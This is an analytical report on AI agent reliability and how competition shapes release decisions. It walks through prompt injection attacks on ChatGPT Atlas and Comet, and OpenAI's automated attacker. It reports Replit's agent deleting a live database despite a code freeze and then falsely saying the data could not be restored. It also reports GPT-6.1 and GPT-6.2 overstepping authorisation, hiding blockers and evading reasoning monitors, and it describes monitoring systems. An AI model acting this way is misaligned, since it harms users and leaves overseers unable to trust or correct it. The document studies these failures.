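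AI companies' own records suggest that agents' reliability differs greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A buyer could learn little about any one kind of work from an average across all of them.

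*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents can complete, as projected from benchmark scores, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

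Part of that gap comes from the projections, which are not METR's measurements. If METR's newest models manage two and a half to six hours at 80%, as estimated above, that is 13 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The measurement errors ErnestScribbler describes are too small to explain that difference. Naam also considers the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. Even so, the internal figures suggest that a buyer would be unwise to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised.

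The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects obtained from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

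The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models had stronger scaffolds than earlier entrants, so better models may not account for the whole increase. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

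A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is very fast progress by a demanding standard, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. The index doesn't distinguish work slightly worse than the professional's from useless work, though a client would treat the two very differently. The automation rate also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed on the same projects a second time.

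Other tests of office work give similarly mixed results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, runs a version of a business-workflow benchmark from the software company Zapier. GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 69%, two points ahead of Grok 4.6. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

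A model can gain new abilities and still make careless mistakes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes are hard for customers to catch because the agent may competently complete a different task from the one they wanted.

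### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When an agent lacks a fact it needs, it can say so or invent one and carry on. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis (2025), measures this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

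A year later, the leading models' rates differed widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. The first gives false answers to 59% of the remaining 400, or 236 questions, and the second to 4%, or 16. A test that counts only correct answers would score both at 60%, although a customer would have to check far more of the first model's work.

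A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' September rankings, *All evaluations*, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. On the firm's combined index, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart. The test also measures knowledge more than conduct, and an agent with a search tool could look up many of the answers.

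### Planted instructions and missing test results

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so an agent could do well on all their measures and still follow an instruction that a stranger had planted in a web page. Developers test separately for this kind of attack, called prompt injection, often with and without the safeguards that the finished product adds to the model.

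VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attacks on Anthropic's agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. If those rates held in real use, a planted instruction that reached 100,000 agents would hijack about 31,500 of them without safeguards and about 500 with them. Even 500 hijacked agents could do considerable harm if they had access to e-mail or bank accounts. Attackers who adapted to the safeguards might also succeed more often than those in the test.

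Such a figure helps buyers choose between products only if rival developers publish comparable ones. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*, from public documents and correspondence with developers. They found that developers generally shared plenty of information about what their agents could do and where customers could use them, but little about safety and risk management. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents, and two of its six categories of information are evaluation and safety.

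Developers have less incentive to make agents safer when safety information is scarce. A developer that spends heavily on resisting prompt injection gains few customers if buyers can't tell its product from a vulnerable one. It might publish its own results, but a rival can avoid looking worse by publishing nothing.

### What differences between rivals suggest about the market

If buyers strongly preferred reliable agents and could recognise them, unreliable ones would lose customers and the leading developers would probably converge on low failure rates. Their guessing rates have not converged in this way. Google's low figures suggest that a leading developer can reduce the rate, so technical limits probably don't explain every rival's rate above 50%.

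Customers may prefer a model that attempts more questions. Programmers who already check an assistant's work lose little from a wrong attempt, so they can buy a model for its capability and catch its errors themselves. Rabanser and colleagues credit such checking for the wide use of coding assistants.

Competition can also reduce reliability without making companies launch earlier. Artificial Analysis argues that a benchmark that counts correct answers but ignores wrong ones gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. A company that wants the top score on such a benchmark would benefit from a model that guesses, even if the company had unlimited time for testing.

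A ranking that penalises wrong answers has the opposite effect, because a developer can now climb it publicly by making its model guess less. The guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis attributes the model's large jump on AA-Omniscience mainly to that drop. OpenAI may have had other reasons to reduce guessing, and the rate rose to 59% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra.

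The three developers scored similarly on the broader measures in the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues call this an industry-wide plateau. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to make agents much more consistent, or no developer expects to earn enough from doing so. Calibration and safety improved, and the researchers think developers deliberately trained for both. They urge developers to target consistency too. But calibration may also be easier to improve, in which case the same effort on consistency would have achieved less.

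In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But people can worry about a fault and still buy the product, so sales would be better evidence of whether they care about reliability. A researcher could find two agents with similar capability and prices but different failure rates, and see whether customers moved to the more dependable one after the difference became public.

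None of these measurements can show that competition caused the gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, so the Princeton study has no developer free of release pressure to compare them with.

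## Agents launched with known flaws

Reliability scores measure how often an agent fails, but not what its developer knew at release. That knowledge is better documented in four cases from the second half of 2025. Two involve browsers with built-in agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The other two involve OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model and a coding agent from the software company Replit.

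### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on October 21, 2025. In its agent mode, ChatGPT clicks, types and moves between web pages for the user, and can act in accounts the user is logged in to.

Several rivals already had similar products. AfroTech, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic launched a browser agent in August and Google added Gemini to Chrome in September. Perplexity had made Comet free on October 2. But OpenAI had introduced its own browsing agent, Operator, in January. The rival launches may have influenced when OpenAI released Atlas, but they probably did not give it the idea.

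OpenAI knew that attackers could hijack the agent in ChatGPT Atlas through prompt injection. In launch week, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned users that agent mode was an early experience that might make mistakes on complex work, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. It also invited new users to import their saved passwords.

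Atlas did have substantial safeguards. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. Users could run it in a "logged-out mode", without access to their accounts. OpenAI had also spent thousands of hours attacking the agent to find weaknesses and had trained the model to ignore planted instructions.

Some of the protection depended on the user, because the agent was supposed to pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. The programmer Simon Willison tested this on a banking site and on GitHub, which hosts software code. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), he reports that the agent carried on after he had switched to another application. One person's test on two sites does not show how often the feature failed, and those sites may not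 have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites. Even a working version would have required patience. Futurism noted that users would have to watch the agent take ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart.

Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a document could redirect the agent. These were demonstrations, and none of the accounts cited here describes a theft from an Atlas user.

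Two months after launching ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI shipped a security update. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company found the weakness behind it by training a second AI model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes a planted instruction, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and the attacking model revises the instruction and tries again. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and gave it to all Atlas users.

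OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, who argued that such testing catches obvious failures but leaves it unclear whose instructions an agent should follow. Eriksen also doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

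In June 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a stronger defence against data theft, called Lockdown Mode. It switches off risky functions, namely agent mode, live browsing and the research tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Users who need this level of protection therefore have to give up the agent.

### The product that replaced Atlas

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close its Atlas browser on August 9, less than ten months after launch. It moved the browsing agent into a new ChatGPT desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI's decision to cut side projects and focus on catching up with Anthropic.

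The replacement can do more than Atlas could at launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and support for logging in to accounts as features. OpenAI had barred the Atlas agent from downloading files in October 2025, so it relaxed at least one restriction while still regarding prompt injection as a lasting problem. Better defences may have justified the change. Competition may also have encouraged it, since an agent that cannot download files is less useful for office work.

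### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released Comet on July 9, 2025, after Operator but before the browser products from Anthropic and Google. It had commissioned a security audit three months earlier. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques for extracting a user's private e-mail. Each required only that the user ask Comet's assistant to summarise a page the attacker had prepared. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

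Sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, reported a similar attack, which also began with a request to summarise a page and reached the user's e-mail. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Trail of Bits advises every company building such products to keep the two apart. Perplexity may have blocked the particular attacks its auditors found without fixing the weakness that made them all possible.

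Perplexity responded quickly, but its first repair was incomplete:

- July 25: Brave reported the flaw.
- July 27: Perplexity put an initial fix in place.
- July 28: Brave found that the fix was incomplete.
- August 13: the flaw appeared to be closed.
- August 20: Brave published its findings, and later discovered that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Brave had an interest in the outcome because it was building its own browsing agent, and it found the flaw while comparing Comet with that agent. Its account is still credible because auditors working for Perplexity had found much the same problem. Competition also improved security here, since a rival tested Comet at its own expense and pressed for repairs. OpenAI may have benefited too, as Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security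 recommendations in Atlas.

On October 1, Brave reported another flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, which attackers could exploit with instructions hidden in images. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone the next day. The company could hardly have assessed the new report overnight, but it had known about this type of attack since April. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib described a similar weakness in another browser, Fellou, and called the problem systemic.

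Perplexity also seems to have underestimated at least one report, about a different flaw in Comet. According to *Perplexing* (2025), by the security firm ActiveFence, Perplexity raised its severity rating for the flaw only after ActiveFence had disclosed it.

Developers facing the same market can respond very differently to the same flaw. In June 2026, the security firm LayerX reported a flaw in six browser agents. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) relays LayerX's account that OpenAI fixed the flaw, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. Competition alone cannot explain these differences. The companies' security budgets, or their views of how serious the flaw was, may have mattered more.

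### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

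The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent was wrong about the backups in the same episode. SaaStr more usefully attributes the backup error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on restoring data.

The deletion was possible because Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data. Users had noticed this limitation, and a reply in the undated forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, which evidently predates the change, explains that Replit did not directly support separate databases. Lemkin had assumed that the test version of the app used its own data.

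On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation, and said the company had begun separating test and live databases over the weekend. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode for planning work without changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as initially a beta feature. According to its current documentation, Replit gives each published app its own live database, though users on its older infrastructure have to switch this on.

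Separate databases limit the damage an agent can do but do not make the agent more reliable. An instruction such as "change nothing" protects live data only if the model follows it every time, whereas an agent without access to that data cannot delete it even if it misreads an instruction. SaaStr welcomed the change but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, a problem it saw in all such products.

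Replit began its most important repair within days, which suggests that it could have made it earlier with modest effort, though it may already have been working on the change. Nothing in these accounts connects the shared database to a rival's launch. Replit may have chosen the simpler design because it was easier for beginners, or because few customers had yet trusted the agent with live data.

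### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

GPT-5.2 differs from the other cases because the dispute is over its release date rather than a flaw OpenAI knew about. OpenAI released the model on December 11, 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3.

On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), which cites a report by The Information, Altman said OpenAI would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. He also promised a new model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

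Other press reports said that OpenAI had moved up GPT-5.2's release date after Gemini 3 came out, and that some staff had asked for more time. If these reports are right, GPT-5.2 is the clearest example in this section of competition speeding up a release.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for launching that week. Simo said the company had been building the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI executives added that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that it existed before Altman's memo.

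That evidence does not settle the question, because a model can take many months to build and still come out two weeks earlier than planned. "Several weeks" of customer testing would have started before the code red, but not necessarily before Google launched Gemini 3. OpenAI's internal schedule from before that launch would be much better evidence.

The code red also complicates the idea that competition draws effort away from quality. Altman moved staff and computing power from new features and a new source of revenue to an existing product. Simo said this had increased the resources for ChatGPT in general. Some of that work may have made ChatGPT more reliable, but a company can also improve a chatbot by making it faster or more pleasant to use. The memo, as reported, does not show how much of the effort went to preventing errors.

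There is little sign that GPT-5.2 was unusually unreliable. In METR's measurements, the gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons was about as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before. A rushed release could still have had faults that METR's software tasks do not detect.

### The case for launching first

Developers argue that some failures appear only when people use a product. Customers give agents tasks that testers would not think of, on websites that no laboratory has copied. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes from February 2026 record that the company had made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of e-mails. A tester with a list of short tasks could easily miss an agent's tendency to give up on long, boring ones.

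Launching also lets a developer see how attackers behave. OpenAI can watch for attacks across all its users, copy the methods in its own tests and train the agent to resist them. A new attack can still harm users before OpenAI blocks it, but Willison, who is otherwise sceptical of browser agents, considers this process a real advantage because that period should be short.

A limited preview can provide much of this evidence with far less harm. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks. If 1,000 preview users each ran ten tasks a day, the agent would make about three such mistakes in a month, with a 95% chance of at least one. With a million similar users, it would make about 3,000. The developer needs only a few cases to discover the fault, so it would learn very little from most of the additional mistakes.

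This reasoning works better for accidents than for attacks. Criminals have little reason to study a product with 1,000 users, so a small preview may look safe until the product becomes popular. Developers can compensate by paying experts to attack the preview, as Perplexity did before it launched Comet.

The argument for launching first also assumes that the developer will keep repairing the product. OpenAI closed Atlas within ten months and warned that anyone who kept using it might stop receiving security updates. But in a message quoted in *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's James Sun wrote that the company had built the new features on what it learned from users who "took a leap of faith".

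### Did these launches need the public?

The flaws in the three agent products could be discovered without a wide release. Trail of Bits found Comet's weakness before launch, and Brave found a similar one while only some people could use the browser. Replit could have recognised the danger of a shared database by reviewing its own design. OpenAI's December update came from an automated attacker running in simulation, which found attack methods that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI might have been able to run that search before October, but the attacking model may not have been ready.

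Comet's staged release limited exposure at first. According to PPC Land, Perplexity initially offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list that grew to millions. This gave the company almost three months of evidence from a smaller group. But a staged release protects people only if the developer uses what it learns to decide when to expand access. Perplexity expanded access even though researchers were still finding the same kind of flaw.

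OpenAI set looser limits on Atlas. Anyone with a Mac could download the browser on the first day, but only customers on three paid plans could use the agent. GPT-5.2 had a narrower trial, in which companies such as Shopify, Zoom and the legal software firm Harvey tested it before the general release. Such companies can compare an agent's work with their own and usually have staff who can investigate a failure.

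The damage at Replit was the easiest to undo because a backup existed, although the customer nearly didn't look for it because of the agent's false report. The browser flaws risked more lasting harm, since users can change a stolen password but cannot make a leaked e-mail private again.

Replit made its main repair after a customer had lost data. Perplexity made repairs after Brave reported flaws that had been demonstrated, with no known theft. OpenAI says its automated testing lets it find attacks before criminals use them, and the December update is consistent with that claim. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that no one was harmed before the update, because a person whose data leaks may never learn that a browser agent was responsible.

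### What a preview label does

OpenAI labeled Atlas as unfinished. Agent mode was "in preview" for individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans and for Business customers, and the whole browser was "in beta" for businesses.

At large organisations and schools, nobody could use Atlas until an administrator switched it on. Individual subscribers got a warning and advice to use logged-out mode, avoid vague requests and monitor the agent. Willison objects that this leaves security decisions to people poorly placed to make them.

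A preview label protects users more when the developer also limits the number of users or the agent's permissions, and sets a test the agent must pass before the limit is lifted. OpenAI restricted its agent's permissions, but its launch announcement set no reliability standard for ending the preview. Without such a standard, a developer can keep the label as long as it is useful as a disclaimer, or drop it when a rival launches a finished product.

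Previews can also help a company compete. They let it show customers and investors that it has an agent, and start collecting evidence from use, without promising that the agent works. The company may later recover the cost of repairs from a larger customer base, which is one reason some economists expect firms to sell first and improve later.

### How common such launches are, and what rivals changed

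These cases cannot show how often developers launch agents with serious known flaws. Lemkin documented the Replit experiment publicly for a large audience, so the deletion became news. A less prominent customer might have received a refund and told nobody. Brave examined Comet because Brave was building a similar product. Agents that work well attract fewer investigations, and companies may never disclose flaws they find and fix themselves. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of all agents launched in some period and the flaws each developer knew about at launch.

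They also do not show what the same companies would have done without rivals. Google offers a partial comparison, because it led the field before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that Google had held back its own chatbot because it still had many problems and people would not have accepted such a product from Google. ChatGPT's success prompted a code red at Google, which later released AI search summaries that, as Goldman recalls, told users to eat glue and rocks.

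That sequence is consistent with competition having lowered Google's standard for release. But ChatGPT may also have made the public more tolerant of errors. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google had less reason to worry that releasing one too would hurt its reputation.

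## Releases delayed or cancelled over unreliable behaviour

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished agent planned for launch in October, while rivals were selling their own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed other work that year, and in 2025 Apple postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri. These cases are evidence against the view that competition simply pushes developers to release as early as possible, though some of them followed public incidents, and it is often hard to establish how much the companies lost by delaying.

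### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It was worse at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting what it had done.

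Both are reliability failures that could affect customers who give an agent ordinary work. GPT-6.1 is therefore more relevant here than OpenAI's August slowdown, which mainly concerned hacking.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and unauthorised behaviour can be hard to separate. If a user asks an agent to update a sales report and it lacks access to one of the databases, a less persistent agent stops and tells the user, while a more persistent one looks for another route, which might be a public copy of the figures or a colleague's password.

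Overstepping and misreporting are also worse together, because users can correct only what they know about. A model that is modestly worse on each test can therefore be much worse for customers. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1% of tasks and conceals 10% of those cases. It would leave 100 hidden oversteps in 100,000 tasks, or 400 if both rates doubled.

Outsiders could not judge how bad GPT-6.1 was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly explained what its two criteria meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli also said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

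The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1, while the Associated Press called it a delay. Both were partly right, because OpenAI dropped that version but launched its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on November 17. This was two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

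Much of what OpenAI has described since the withdrawal concerns safeguards around the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the two GPT-6.2 models and strengthened its internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes three layers of safeguards: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers have it.

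Such layers can keep an agent out of a system it should not enter, much as separate databases protect Replit's customers. They help less when an agent misreports what it did, which a monitor can catch only by comparing the agent's message with a record of its actions.

GPT-6.2 seems to have reversed the increase in overstepping seen in GPT-6.1. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that resemble agents' work. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test that GPT-6.1 failed may have been a different one.

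GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work, a fault that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers under the heading "blocker deception". For example, a coding agent might find that it cannot run a set of tests, then hand over the code without saying so. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites an article in The New Stack that says OpenAI's own tests showed the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline does not name the comparison model. The starting rate also matters, since a rise from 1% to 2% would trouble customers far less than one from 20% to 40%.

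OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at a closely related kind of reporting. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than GPT-6.2. OpenAI may also have objected mainly to the combination of overstepping and concealment, and considered concealment alone tolerable. Or it may have lowered its standard after Anthropic began selling a strong new model on November 9. GPT-6.1's scores and a release threshold written down in advance would help distinguish these explanations.

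The comparison is also valid only if the tests were equally informative for each model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. Barez said in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause.

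Early users did not find GPT-6.2 especially dependable. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, collected several hostile reactions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the model very unstable and odd. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer judged it basically unusable eight minutes after launch, which is too soon to learn much about an agent's reliability.

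### The slowdowns of 2026

The withdrawal came after a summer in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had exceeded their instructions during tests. The main events ran as follows:

- August 7: OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and slowed its development.
- August 18: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold.
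- August 28: it restarted one large training run.
- September 3: it released GPT-6 Astra.
- Late September: it paused training of its most advanced models.
- September 28: it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra.
- September 29: the White House Accord followed, on the day set for AI executives to meet President Donald Trump in Washington.
- November 30: Anthropic announced a training delay and two other restrictions.

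Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the August slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. OpenAI's preparedness framework, a policy first published in 2023, required the slowdown because it obliged the company to put the right safeguards in place before going further.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face breach the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on the latest models meant for release.

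OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

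OpenAI thus spent a substantial amount on care in a highly competitive market. Most of it went on keeping models contained during research, which helps customers only indirectly. But OpenAI also said in August that it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions. The following month, GPT-6.1 nevertheless did worse on reporting. A developer can spend more on reliability and still get a less reliable agent, so spending data alone would not settle whether competition harms customers.

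In September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Amodei set out the case in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI then disclosed further incidents, including agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation, and paused training of its most advanced models. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Around the same time, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A pause in training delays future products, but the company can still sell models it has already trained.

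Anthropic's measures came two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

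A pause in training can delay capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so some of the lost progress is recovered when the large run begins. The estimate does not cover reliability. Six extra weeks of alignment work might make the next agent noticeably more careful, even if its capabilities were nearly unchanged.

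### Apple's improved Siri

Apple was behind its rivals when it delayed its upgrade to Siri. In June 2024 it announced a version that would draw on a user's messages and files and take actions across apps, which would have made it an agent. It advertised the features with its next iPhone, but in March 2025 it said they would take longer than expected. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained in June 2025 that the work had not met the company's quality standard.

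Bloomberg reported that the Siri features had worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time in Apple's tests. If each request succeeds independently at those rates, a user who makes five requests has a 13% to 33% chance that all of them work. Many chatbots were no more dependable on difficult questions, but Siri would have been acting on users' own messages and appointments, and users expected it to work without supervision.

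Apple delayed its assistant while competitors were moving ahead with theirs. Amazon had announced a rebuilt Alexa less than two weeks before Apple admitted the delay, and Google was putting its Gemini assistant on phones. Apple could probably wait because it earns most of its money from devices, and an assistant that sent messages to the wrong people could have damaged trust in those devices.

Apple promised the features before they worked, perhaps because investors and customers were asking how it would respond to ChatGPT. If so, competition led to an early announcement instead of an early release. Customers who had bought phones because of the advertisements sued, but no unreliable agent had acted on their data.

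### Harm, rivals and cost

None of the accounts of GPT-6.1 mentions harm to a customer, and OpenAI found the faults in its own tests. The GPT-6.1 case is therefore a better example of precaution than the August slowdown, which began after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. But OpenAI had already learned from those earlier incidents what an overstepping agent could do and what the publicity would be like. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's measures in November, though Anthropic's agents had also been involved in incidents that summer. Of these cases, only Apple's hold came before any comparable public failure by the company's own agents.

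Political pressure is another possible explanation. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, just over a week before OpenAI described its August measures. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) asks how much that threat influenced the company. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 the day before the White House meeting, when a scandal over a new agent would have been especially damaging and a show of restraint especially useful. Jain's explanation is still credible because he named specific faults in the model, though politics may have affected how much weight OpenAI gave them.

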